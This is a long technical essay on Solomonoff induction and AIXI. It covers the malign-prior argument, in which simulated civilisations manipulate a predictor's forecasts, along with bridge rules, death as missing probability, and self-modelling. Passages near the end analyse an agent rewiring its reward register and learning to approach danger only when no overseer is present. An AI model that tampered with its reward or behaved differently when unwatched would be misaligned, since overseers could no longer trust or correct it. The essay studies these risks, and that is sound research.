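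Cohen's argument therefore rules out control over the mixture as a whole, but not over predictions that follow a long, recognisable stretch of data. He came close to accepting this when he granted that writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in a world makes the world's program more likely to print that string, though he still regarded such influence as extremely limited and imprecise.

They also disagreed about how much effort the inhabitants would have to make. Christiano pointed out that if they act with a probability of only 1%, they lose about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objected that the benefit shrinks along with the effort. Someone who buys $100 shoes with a probability of 1% spends $1 on average, but gets the shoes only one time in a hundred. That would be correct if influence were proportional to weight, but it depends on their share of the total weight. If the inhabitants'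 programs start with 1,000 times the weight of the camera program, they have 99.9% of the total, and at a hundredth of their original weight they would still have about 91%. Acting rarely therefore reduces their influence much less when they have a large lead than when the contest is close.

### A search with no inhabitants

Cohen's better objection is that if the inhabitants win because they look only at important predictions, a third kind of program could do the same thing directly. It would search simulated universes for data that somebody is using to make an important decision, and print those data. No one inside this program would have a reason to print anything else. Cohen estimated how many bits each route needs, leaving out the bits that specify our camera among the important predictions, since that number is the same for both.

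| Step | Cohen's best guess | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants with goals appear | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy data for important predictions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to depart from the data later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with inhabitants | 96 | 47–277 |
| Direct search | 30 | 18–100 |

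The second row is included because the data eliminate a rule that starts reading at the beginning of time, since it prints a long stretch of junk before anyone exists to control its output. Cohen's best guesses favor the direct search by 66 bits, though the two ranges overlap. If the direct search does win, the inductor has learned our universe and a correct bridge rule, which locates the camera by what people use it for.

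Christiano thought that this comparison still favoured the inhabitants. A program that searches universes for a pattern could look for something conspicuous that a civilization has built in order to be found, rather than for important predictions, which are hard to define. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify. Such a program would also save most of the bits in the first three rows. Cohen agreed that the saving would be significant, but guessed that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits. He also lowered his figure for the third row from 40 to 25. Christiano took the fourth and fifth rows to mean that only one civilization in a million would make the attempt, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

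Both sides were guessing at the length of programs that nobody has written. In the earlier table, the inhabitants led by more than a thousand bits because they were compared with a rule that describes a register in the language of physics. Compared with a direct search, they lead or trail by a few dozen bits at most on these guesses, so the result depends on questions such as how many civilizations would choose to print the data.

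### Inhabitants who can't compute the prior

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raised a different difficulty. Nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They can only study practical procedures that resemble it. These have to favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that simulates an entire universe before printing its first bit is extremely slow. The procedures they can study would therefore give such programs almost no weight, even though the universal prior gives them a lot.

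Simulation also has a timing problem. Suppose the inhabitants simulate a universe in which someone runs a procedure that includes the program they themselves live in. Each nested level runs more slowly than the one that contains it, so by the time the inhabitants see the procedure read their output, the event it read may be far in their own past.

A reader replied that theorists often reason about idealised agents and correct for the differences later, and that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust them without simulating the government. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail completely, however small the difference they ignore. A theory that leaves out the thin layer of slowed air around an aeroplane wing, for example, gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. A prior that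 contains approximations of itself might be a problem of this sort.

The objection does little to prevent the copying when the data come from a camera bolted to a wall. Unless someone uses the predictions to change what the camera sees, the frames depend on the physics of the laboratory, which the inhabitants can simulate without knowing anything about the prior. Planning a useful departure from the data is harder, because they have to anticipate how the reader of the prediction will react. The objection matters most for their motive. If nobody in a computable universe can use the real prior, they can influence only people in uncomputable universes or people who reason about the prior approximately. Christiano had the second group in mind. This could make willing civilizations much rarer than one in a thousand, but they would have to be extremely rare to overcome a lead of a thousand bits.

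### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, at first rejected Christiano's argument. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he called the universe that contains the predictor Predictoria and the one that contains the manipulators Adversaria. He thought the hypothesis "Adversaria is simulating us" added an unnecessary extra to Predictoria's ordinary physics, so it should have less weight than the physics alone. He also held that if Solomonoff induction gave the possibility serious weight, we should too, in which case it would hardly count as an attack.

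Later that year he partly changed his mind after talking with several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that he had overlooked the bits the ordinary hypothesis needs to point to a planet with life and then to a sensor. It needs them because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. He had thought that Adversaria needed the same pointer, but its inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they narrow the search themselves, without extra bits in the program. Which hypothesis is simpler then depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits than the pointer.

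Wyeth isn't sure which takes more bits, but he argues that the pointer can't be much longer. If life comes to fill Adversaria, a program that has Adversaria's physics needs few further bits to define intelligence, and that definition makes our planet easy to find. An honest program could therefore simulate Adversaria just to define intelligence. With the earlier figures, it would need 112 bits for Adversaria, 40 to choose one prediction in a trillion, and some number E to turn a universe full of agents into a rule that finds and reads our camera. The inhabitants' program needs 178 bits for the same job, so it is shorter only if E is more than 26. That seems quite possible, but the lead is then E − 26 bits, which may be far less than 1,072.

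Wyeth also quotes an argument by Wei Dai that relies on the number of replicas rather than on a conspicuous location. Suppose Adversaria has the same laws as Predictoria but a different starting state. Its inhabitants build a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria's planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. Pointing to one replica takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, so together the replicas have about a trillion times as much weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. The estimate assumes that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often go on to build such replicas.

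Unlike Christiano's version, this one would also be a problem for a reasoner that knew it was running on a computer. Jessica Taylor had already made that point in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017). If aliens stock other planets with copies of our civilization and feed the copies' predictors a message of their choosing, then most predictors with our data are on such planets. Expecting the message may then be correct, as Wyeth first thought. The complexity of bridge rules causes only the part of the problem that a reasoner would avoid by knowing it was running on a computer.

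Wyeth changed his mind only partly. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and care about events in other universes, though Wyeth suspects that such caring may be a philosophical mistake. Its hypotheses also lose weight each time they predict an intervention that doesn't happen. Moments that take few bits to specify become rare over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody will intervene, though this could take many years. Wei Dai replies that the inhabitants can abandon a replica after intervening and start another from the latest untouched state, which keeps up the number of replicas. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

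### The wrong world with the right frames

If the inhabitants' program wins, the inductor has learned a world and a bridge rule, as the defenders of Solomonoff induction said it would. But the world is the wrong one, and the rule reads from a place that has no physical connection to the camera. The inhabitants simulate our laboratory, so a decoder could even recover the position of the furniture from the program's memory. Still, the program prints whatever frames the inhabitants write, and its output would change if they wrote something else.

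The predictive claim still holds because the error bound also covers this case. With the figures in the first table, total log loss can't exceed the camera program's 41,250 bits. The predictor uses about 40,178 of these in arriving at the inhabitants' program, which leaves about 1,072 for all the departures together. That is enough for one prediction that is almost certain to be wrong, or for several hundred that are merely bad, and the inhabitants can choose when these predictions occur.

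Xu considers the objection that a predictor that is accurate at first and misleading later must be longer than one that is always accurate. He answers that the inhabitants work out this strategy for themselves, so the program doesn't have to specify it and is penalized only for the bits that specify their willingness to use it.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Kosoy suggested shortening the correct hypothesis instead. The designers could let programs refer to the predictor's own source code in fewer bits, so that "find the place where this code is running" becomes a short bridge rule. If this cut the camera's rule from 1,250 bits to 10, the camera program in the first table would take 40,010 bits and be the shortest by 168 bits. The change wouldn't help against Wei Dai's replicas, which run the same code. Kosoy treats it as only half of a defence, meant to give the correct hypothesis a weight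 comparable to those of the malign ones. The other half is to make the agent cautious wherever the remaining hypotheses disagree.

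## What the learned rule predicts when the sensor is changed or destroyed

Even a program that simulates the right laboratory, with nobody inside it tampering with the output, can take its frames from more than one place. At least four bridge rules fit everything the camera on the wall has sent so far:

- The place rule reads the electric field at fixed distances from the laboratory wall, at the points where the register happens to be.
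- The camera rule follows the original camera and reads the signal at its output socket.
- The register rule follows the machine's input register and reads whatever reaches it.
- The memory rule follows the machine's disk and reads the log in which the machine records each frame.

The place rule measures from the wall so that its points move with the Earth. The camera rule reads the output socket because the bits already have their final form there. A rule that read the light sensor instead would need extra code to reproduce the camera's processing.

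While nobody touches the equipment, all four rules predict the same bits, so only their lengths affect their relative weights. Their predictions differ when something changes.

| Change | Place rule | Camera rule | Register rule | Memory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician plugs in a new camera and leaves the old one running on a bench | new view | view from the bench | new view | new view |
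| The machine moves next door on a longer cable | field in an empty spot | usual view | usual view | usual view |
| Someone feeds a recording into the cable | recording | live room | recording | recording |
| A disk fault scrambles the log | usual view | usual view | usual view | scrambled frames |

The register rule is right in the first three cases. In the last case, the answer depends on whether the predictor uses the frames as they arrive or reads them back from the disk.

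### Swapping the camera

Suppose the camera rule is the shortest of the four and the register rule is 25 bits longer. The camera rule then has 2^25 (about 33.5 million) times as much weight, and no amount of ordinary video changes this ratio. On day 40 the technician plugs in a new camera that faces the window. The old one is still running on a bench, filming the ceiling. The camera rule predicts video of the ceiling, and the register rule predicts video of the window.

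Suppose each pixel is one bit, light or dark, and each rule assigns 99% probability to the value it predicts and 1% to the other, to allow for noise. A pixel that looks the same in both views doesn't change the odds. If a pixel differs between the views and arrives as the register rule predicts, it multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by 99, a gain of about 6.6 bits.

| Differing pixels so far | Odds |
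|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5 million to 1 for the camera rule |
| 1 | 339,000 to 1 for the camera rule |
| 2 | 3,400 to 1 for the camera rule |
| 3 | 35 to 1 for the camera rule |
| 4 | 2.9 to 1 for the register rule |
| 5 | 283 to 1 for the register rule |

The register rule gains the greater weight at the fourth differing pixel, when the new data have reduced the other rule's weight by more than 25 bits. If the two views differ in a quarter of their pixels, this happens around the sixteenth pixel in a frame of 307,200. The predictor's log loss from the swap is about 25 bits higher than that of someone who believed the register rule from the start.

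The camera rule could still fit the data with a patch such as "follow the old camera until frame 86,400,000, then follow the new one". The frame number takes about 26 bits, and if finding the new camera from the old one takes another 60, the patch adds 86 bits. The register rule is only 25 bits longer than the unpatched camera rule and covers every swap, so it is 61 bits shorter than the patched rule. Each further swap would add a patch of about the same length to the camera rule. When the technician changes the camera a second time, the predictor therefore predicts the new view from the first pixel.

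Swaps also favour programs that model the hardware, even crudely. The 20,000-bit room program described earlier has a viewpoint near the ceiling but no cable or register, so it too needs a patch after every swap. At 86 bits a patch, about 465 swaps would use up its 40,000-bit advantage in length over the full physical simulation. Adding a crude model of a camera, a cable and a machine to the room program would help much sooner. If that model takes 500 bits, it saves more than that in patches after six swaps. A predictor whose hardware often changes would soon learn something about its input channel, though not necessarily in terms of particles and fields.

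### What small losses teach about larger ones

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, doubts that a Solomonoff-style agent could learn about its own destruction from experience of this kind. The post is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Several readers replied with cases in which small losses prepare the agent for a total one.

The commenter itaibn0 imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever one machine breaks, the agent stops receiving data from that place and can no longer act there. A similar predictor might have four cameras in four rooms, each supplying a quarter of every frame. After a technician has unplugged three of them, the results fit a short rule that an unplugged camera's quarter goes black. If the last camera is unplugged too, this rule predicts an entirely black frame. A rival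 rule could make an exception for the last camera, but if the exception adds 15 bits, the rival has about 1/33,000 of the short rule's weight.

Watching another machine break is less informative. The commenter cromulented argued that an agent learns nothing about its own death from seeing an anvil crush its twin, because the twin's destruction doesn't interrupt the agent's own data. In reply, matheist imagined a room of machines running a computable approximation of AIXI, with mirrors, cameras and sockets through which each could read the data the others received.

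Data from a single location never test what a bridge rule would return anywhere else, but a predictor connected through sockets to ten machines receives data from ten locations. Ten separate rules of 1,250 bits would take 12,500 bits, while one shared rule plus 10 bits to pick out each machine takes 1,350, so the shared rule would dominate the mixture. If an anvil then lands on one machine and its socket delivers only static, the shared rule predicts static for any machine under an anvil, including the predictor's own. Exempting one machine would take extra bits, and a rule that needed 30 more would have about a billionth of the shared rule's weight.

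In both cases, the prediction is that the data will turn black or meaningless, even though the data would actually stop if an anvil crushed the predictor's only machine.

### When there is no register left

The reader who proposed f(S(t)) under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* also considered what happens when AIXI evaluates an action that would destroy the machine it runs on. AIXI can still calculate the state of the world afterwards, but f has nothing to return. The reader granted that AIXI "will have to start using a different model for its inputs", and that the result would be unpredictable.

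The reader then pointed out that f would probably still have a value. If a row of capacitors stores the inputs, f may be the electric field at a list of points, and there is still a field at those points after someone smashes the capacitors. This is the place rule, and for a crushed machine it returns whatever fields remain in the wreckage. The camera rule predicts an ordinary view of the laboratory, with the crushed machine in it, because the camera is still on the wall. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger likewise guesses that an agent that has only ever perceived a laboratory would expect to go on perceiving it after an anvil hit the agent.

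For the register rule, the prediction depends on what the program does when its search fails. If a marker is missing from the text, Python's `index` command stops the program with an error, while `find` returns −1 and the program continues. A program meant to print the character after the marker then prints the first character of the text, even if it is irrelevant. Because `find` is one letter shorter than `index`, the version that uses it is 8 bits shorter and has 256 times as much weight. The version that stops gets a probability of about 0.4%. In a language with the two names swapped, the version that stops would get 99.6%.

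These programs fit past percepts equally well, and no later percept will distinguish them. So a predictor's forecast about its own destruction can depend on a detail of its programming language as small as the length of a command's name.

### The anvil argument

Bensinger argues that the forecast will always favour more experience. In the dialogue, Xia suggests adding a special symbol, DEATH, to the usual 0 and 1, and deleting every program that prints anything else after it. Alternatively, the mixture could include programs that halt. Bensinger answers that neither would help. A program that prints the observed history and then DEATH forever is longer than at least one program that prints the same history and then more of the same. Halting also takes an extra instruction, and nothing the agent has experienced would have required it. An agent that has never seen its body destroyed will therefore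 not expect an anvil to be followed by DEATH.

Xia replies that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the leading predictions should be 2 and then zeros forever, so an endless blank can be a likely forecast. Bensinger concedes this but doubts that the experiences leading up to a cliff edge would look like such a countdown. By then the agent has a long and complicated history in which every run of zeros has ended in a 1 and every punishment has eventually stopped. He compares the agent to someone who has had a series of implausible accidents while making toast. That person wouldn't conclude that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt.

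The comparison is fair for an agent whose data have never been interrupted. But the argument fails as a general claim, because an ending doesn't always take an extra instruction. In the Python example, one command stops the program and another lets it continue, and which is shorter depends on the language. The standard mixture also doesn't need a DEATH symbol or a halting instruction, because it already includes programs that stop producing output, as Wyeth pointed out in a comment on the post. He added that the probability of output stopping eventually approaches zero, but that this can still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

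Power cuts could make the shortest program refer to the machine's power supply. Suppose the laboratory's machine sometimes loses power for a few minutes. The predictor receives nothing during a cut, not even black frames, so in its data the clock on the wall jumps from, say, 12:00 to 12:10 between one frame and the next. A program could list each jump separately, using about 26 bits for the frame at which it happens and 17 for its length, if no cut lasts more than an hour. Ten cuts would take 430 bits. The instruction "print frames only while the machine has power" might take 50 bits and would cover all ten.

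If an anvil then crushes the machine, power never returns. A program with this instruction goes on simulating the laboratory but prints nothing more. Any program that prints more needs an exception, such as "unless the power has been off for a week". By the bound given earlier, programs whose exceptions share a 20-bit trigger together have at most about a millionth of the weight. The predictor would have learned from harmless events to be almost certain that its data were about to end.

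Another commenter, Armok_GoB, had similarly suggested teaching the agent that whenever its voltage fails, time skips forward to when someone restores it. The power cuts would also be evidence against rules that predict the agent's percepts will continue from another machine, if a suitable one was running nearby then.

Bensinger raised a second objection in the comments, that a halting program predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world without AIXI. Cyan replied that the hypotheses model a whole universe and can easily represent states of it that don't include the agent. Cyan is right about the program with the power instruction. Its simulated laboratory continues after its output ends, and could in principle include a technician cleaning up afterward.

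Cyan also argued that programs that predict experience after destruction should be longer, because they treat the matter that runs the agent's computation as special. itaibn0 objected that every successful program must treat that matter as special, since it has to find the agent's data there. Both points are correct. A bridge rule has to single out one register, but after power cuts, a program needs extra bits to specify that this register, unlike other hardware, keeps supplying data after it is destroyed.

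When Cyan remarked that children would also be maimed or killed without precautions and supervision, Bensinger agreed that the right design is not enough without other things, including large and representative data. He added that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. A predictor with a suitable history can arrive at a conception of death as the end of its data stream. It may still be unable to foresee damage that alters its memory or reasoning, because the bridge rule describes only what reaches the register.

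### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the share of probability missing from the mixture as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For a history h and an action a, they define the loss at the next step as

L(h, a) = 1 − the sum, over all possible percepts e, of the probability of e given h and a.

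If the possible percepts have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the loss is the remaining 10%. An agent dies at a step if the environment returns no percept. It can then take no further action, because its policy chooses actions only from histories that end in a percept.

Death can also be defined as a state that the agent can never leave and where it receives the same percept forever. An environment with missing probability can be converted into this kind by assigning the missing probability to a new "death percept". If that percept carries a reward of zero, every policy has the same expected reward in both environments. An agent can therefore act as if it understood death without having any symbol for it, contrary to what Bensinger's search for a DEATH output might suggest.

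Adding a constant to all rewards normally doesn't change what an agent that knows its environment prefers, but it can here because the reward for death is fixed at zero. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.3 in every cycle if it stays alive. It avoids death, which is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.7 per cycle and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids actions that mean certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a certainly and immediately fatal action whenever one is available.

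An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the danger from experience. AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero if the environment is safe, but it also falls if the environment is dangerous. Martin and colleagues compare the dangerous environment with a normalized copy in which the agent never dies, because the missing probability is shared among the percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. Each time the agent survives a risk, the dangerous environment loses weight relative to the safe copy. Only the agent's death would count in favour of the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

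For example, suppose a predictor's machine has a 1% chance of being destroyed each day. Each day of survival multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 days the factor is 0.37, and after 1,000 days it is about 1 in 23,000. If the safe copy takes 20 more bits to specify, it overtakes the dangerous hypothesis after about 1,380 days. Of 1,000 such predictors, about 366 are still running after 100 days. Each of these assigns a higher probability to being safe than it did at the start, although about four of them will be destroyed within the next day.

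Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero in the limit, even in a dangerous environment. This limit applies only if the agent survives forever, and with a constant risk of 1% a day, the chance of that is zero. The theorem is more informative where the risk shrinks quickly enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. The day-by-day result applies in both cases.

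These results support part of what Bensinger said, but for a different reason. A long-lived inductor may well become too confident that its data will continue. This would happen because it can observe only its own survival, not because it lacks a hypothesis in which the data stop.

### When missing probability is not death

The link between missing probability and death is open to doubt. A program may fit every frame so far and then produce no more because it gets stuck in an endless calculation unrelated to the laboratory. The mixture can't exclude such programs, and their lack of output isn't evidence of a falling anvil. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

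They propose treating it as ignorance instead. Suppose that programs with 70% of the weight predict a 1, programs with 20% predict a 0, and the rest print nothing. If printing nothing means death, the chance that the data end here is 10%. If it means ignorance, the probability of a 1 is between 70% and 80%, and the mixture doesn't determine where. Solomonoff proposed a third option, which is to ignore the programs that print nothing and rescale the others, so that the probability of a 1 is 7/9, or about 78%.

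An agent needs to choose between these, though a predictor hardly does. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action always brings a reward of 1. The perilous action brings a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each step, so always playing safe has a total value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

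If the agent treats the missing probability as the probability of death, it values the perilous action at 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3 and chooses the safe one. On the pessimistic version of the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst rewards that the rules allow after the data run out. The lowest possible reward here is 1 rather than 0, which raises the value to 4/3. If the agent rescales the probabilities, its model no longer includes the peril, and the value is 2.

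| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always perilous |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent uses the same mixture in all three rows, but it avoids the peril only under the first treatment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the first two treatments coincide when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, since the worst continuation then yields no reward, just as death does. In general, learning the correct probabilities doesn't determine how an agent should value an end to its data.

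### Predicting an end and choosing one

Log loss is computed only on percepts that arrive. A predictor that always forecasts more ordinary frames incurs no loss for failing to predict that an anvil will destroy its machine, because there is no later frame to score. An accurate forecast can even lead to a higher loss. Suppose the machine has a 50% chance of surviving the night. If it survives, a predictor that gave survival a 50% probability loses 1 bit on the first morning frame, in addition to any loss from the picture, while a predictor that was certain of survival avoids that bit. If the machine is destroyed, neither predictor loses anything. The error bound therefore gives no assurance about forecasts of destruction, but mistakes in those forecasts don't count against the predictive claim either.

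An agent has to compare the outcomes of different actions, including ones it will never take. The reader who proposed f(S(t)) warned that an agent whose rewards have been very low may expect them to be closer to average under whatever model applies after its machine is gone, and would then favour its own destruction. The same reader thought that tampering with the inputs would usually look unattractive, since the agent would expect the machine's actions to stop matching its intentions while its reward still depended on those actions. But if the agent believed that its choices would still affect the world without the machine, it would not be reluctant to tamper.

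The bridge rule an agent learns can also affect whether it tampers with its reward. Suppose an agent receives a higher reward the closer a thermometer's reading is to 20 degrees. One rule computes the reward from the temperature of the room, and another takes it from the register that stores the reward. Both fit the data while the thermometer works. An agent guided by the first rule would heat the room, and one guided by the second might rewire the register. A single faulty reading would be evidence for the second rule, so the same reading that corrects the agent's predictions could also make it more inclined to tamper.

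Xia proposes training the agent by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, until it fears every plausible danger. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. First, the agent would learn what its programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what actually is. Second, small, temporary punishments wouldn't deter it from checking whether there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. Third, it would notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button, and would correctly predict that it could approach the cliff unpunished when nobody was there. The third reason is the strongest, because the training protects the agent less as the agent gets better at modeling where its rewards come from.

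Other readers expected the agent to work out the danger for itself. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagined an agent that finds a laptop, flips a bit in it and sees blue. After enough such experiments, the agent would infer that dropping an anvil on the laptop would be bad for the agent itself. In the later discussion, dankane described an agent that discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own choices. A harmless test would show that its choices affect the world only through this computer, so destroying the computer would leave the agent unable to affect its rewards. Bensinger thought the scenario reasonable, but replied that the agent would regard the computer as a tool, and that people are more careful with themselves than with a useful toy. But if all of the agent's future reward depends on the tool, the agent has a strong reason to be careful with it.

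Hutter seems to hold a similar view. According to Wyeth, who discussed the anvil problem with him, Hutter thinks it won't matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its actions through its own camera, much as people see their own hand holding the pen when they write. AIXI may not compress the bits that encode its actions, but it will compress what it sees of their results, and so build a model of its hardware. Wyeth made an exception for the part that produces and stores the action bits. Self-observation should teach an agent where its arm and camera are. How much it teaches about the loss of the whole machine depends on whether the agent has seen anything comparable, such as a power cut.

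In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff, which means certain death. An agent that believes this never jumps. Its path involves no risk, so the hypothesis that the cliff is deadly and the hypothesis that the agent can't die make the same predictions at every step, and their relative weights never change. The agent becomes sure that it will live forever on its present path. It still believes, correctly, that jumping would kill it, but that belief comes from its initial weights and not from experience.

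Different initial weights could have led the agent to destroy itself, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that AIXI has no known counterpart to the theorem that limits how much the choice of universal machine matters for Solomonoff induction. The two Python commands show how small a change might be enough. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 0.1 in each cycle, and that any program that continues after the anvil falls predicts an average reward of 0.5. If silence has a probability of 0.4%, the agent expects about 0.498 per cycle from dropping the anvil, and therefore drops it. If the names `find` and `index` were swapped, silence would have a probability of 99.6%, and the agent would expect about 0.002 and leave the anvil alone.

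## Why the predictor is missing from its own hypotheses

A bridge rule describes how percepts reach the register. The machine then compares programs with the data and computes a forecast. This is also a physical process, and Bensinger's deeper objection is that Solomonoff induction has no hypotheses about it.

### The link that no evidence can change

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that AIXI has a bridge axiom, which equates sensing a 3 with a program's printing a 3. AIXI can't represent the hypothesis that sensing a 3 is some pattern of bits, such as 000110100110, inside the world the program simulates.

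This does little harm for percepts, because programs can still contain rival bridge rules that can be tested against the data. The axiom only specifies which part of a program counts as its forecast. Every predictor needs a convention like this, and this one involves no assumption about the camera that could turn out to be false.

But the axiom covers only percepts. Bensinger gives the example of a hallucinogen. Someone who has seen what the drug does to other people can expect the walls to seem to move and their own reasoning to be poor for a few hours, so they might give their car keys to a friend before taking it. A Solomonoff inductor could learn to predict the moving walls. But it reasons through the formula that weighs the hypotheses, and no hypothesis includes the possibility that this formula will stop working properly.

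Bensinger wrote in the comments that AIXI can consider "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which thing in the world one is. A bridge rule supplies part of that information by identifying the register that the percepts come from, but it doesn't identify the computation next to that register as the inductor's own.

Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, suggests giving it more data. A scanner could read the machine's transistors and send a 0 for each positive voltage and a 1 for each negative one, so that AIXI would learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings correctly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories. That assumption is part of the equation that defines AIXI, so no reading can be evidence against it.

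### A wiped disk and a faster chip

A bare predictor copes fairly well with small changes to its memory. Suppose a technician flips one pixel in the stored record of day 12. Solomonoff induction conditions on whatever the record now contains, so a program that printed the true frames no longer fits unless it is patched. Specifying one pixel in 40 days of video takes about 45 bits, and rival programs need a similar patch, so the forecast for the next frame hardly changes. Some programs even account for the edit by simulating the technician and printing the edited record.

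However, the error bound no longer applies, because its proof multiplies successive predictions, each conditioned on the previous record plus one new item. If someone rewrites the record between two predictions, the product is no longer M(x) for any stream x. Changing a single pixel does little damage, but a technician who rewrote the record every night could cause unlimited losses.

An agent also has to plan around its memory. Suppose AIXI reads a four-digit code on Monday and will receive a reward of 1 if it enters the code on Tuesday. On Monday evening it can earn 0.1 by letting a technician erase the code from its disk with a magnet. AIXI's leading program may predict the state of the disk perfectly, but AIXI's programs take its actions as inputs, and AIXI evaluates a plan by assuming that on Tuesday it will choose the best action given everything it has perceived, including the code.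 It therefore expects 1.1 if it accepts and 1 if it refuses. In fact, with the code erased, the machine will have to guess among 10,000 codes, so accepting is worth only 0.1001.

AIXI can learn about faults that occur after it selects an action. If its right arm moves whenever it selects the action for the left, that is just a different computable environment, and AIXI can see the result through its camera. The magnet is harder to handle because it changes how the machine selects actions.

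One commenter pointed out that AIXI does have hypotheses that cover this case. In some programs, a simulated subroutine called AGENT takes over at a certain moment, and AIXI's actions have no effect after that. If AGENT is the machine with its blank disk, the program predicts a wrong code on Tuesday whatever AIXI plans. An AIXI that gave such programs enough weight would refuse the magnet.

Programs in which AGENT takes over are unlikely to have enough weight. Specifying the moment of the takeover could take about 26 bits, as many as specifying one frame in 40 days of video, which reduces a program's weight by a factor of 67 million. Experience wouldn't necessarily make up the difference. Suppose the machine's record shows that after an earlier wipe it entered a wrong code and got no reward. An ordinary program can account for this, because it takes the recorded action as given and has to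 predict only the reward. AIXI never scores its programs on how well they predict its actions, so it can't learn from its record that wiped disks lead to bad choices.

Upgrades raise the same problem. Suppose installing a faster chip would lose the machine 5 units of reward but increase its average reward from 0.6 to 0.7 per cycle, making up the loss in 50 cycles. In AIXI's formula, every future action is already the best available, so the chip's value is −5.

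The commenter dankane imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs match its own choices, and expected AIXI to upgrade the computer so that its outputs came closer to those of an ideal inductor. Bensinger agreed that AIXI could learn to do this, but thought AIXI would not expect changes to the computer to disturb its own reasoning. The scenario also requires AIXI to give a lot of weight to programs in which the computer, rather than AIXI's formula, determines what happens next.

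### A naturalized reasoner inside the mixture

Xia replies more generally that any naturalized reasoner people could build would presumably be computable, so the mixture already contains it as a program. If that program predicts percepts better than the other programs, it will gain weight until the inductor's forecasts follow its own.

The error bound supports this. If a naturalized reasoner takes 80,000 bits to write down, Solomonoff induction's total log loss exceeds that reasoner's by at most about 80,000 bits, however long the stream. The bound covers every percept that arrives, including readings from Xia's scanner, provided nobody edits the record.

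Bensinger answers that for every such program, simpler ones copy its past successes and then make different, non-naturalistic predictions. He says that containing a good reasoner is not enough, because the inductor also needs a way to determine when to defer to it. Someone who ran all possible programs and never updated the programs' weights would also be running a copy of Bensinger, but would pay no attention to it.

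Whether a simpler imitator exists depends on how the naturalized program works. Suppose it includes 1,000 bits of special code for what magnets do to disks. If no magnet has ever come near the machine, deleting this code leaves a program that fits the past data equally well and has 2^1,000 times the weight. But if the program derives the effect of magnets from the laws it already uses to predict the electric motor in the ceiling fan, there is no special code to delete. An imitator would have to add an exception for disks, and a 20-bit exception would reduce its weight to about a millionth of the original program's. Bensinger is therefore right about knowledge that has to be encoded separately, but not about knowledge that follows from laws already tested against the data.

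Xia's reply shows that no computable naturalized reasoner can keep outperforming Solomonoff induction at predicting percepts, but Bensinger's answer shows that this guarantees nothing about the first magnet. There is another problem, which neither of them raises here. Even if the naturalized program had nearly all the weight, AIXI would use only its forecasts of percepts. The program might describe in detail how magnets ruin the machine's judgement, and AIXI would still plan as if its own later choices were certain to be the best ones.

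### What no program can compute

Even if the weights were right, a formal obstacle would remain, because no program can calculate the inductor's forecasts. Suppose a program P could. A slightly longer program, Q, could run P and always print the bit that P rates as less likely. The inductor would give each of these bits a probability of at most one half, so its loss would grow by at least one bit per prediction, without limit. But the error bound caps its total loss on Q's output at about the length of Q, so P can't exist.

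The ideal inductor lies outside its own class of programs in the sense that no program can calculate the probabilities that the mixture M assigns and act on them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that M does belong to the class in another sense. A program with random inputs can generate streams with those probabilities.

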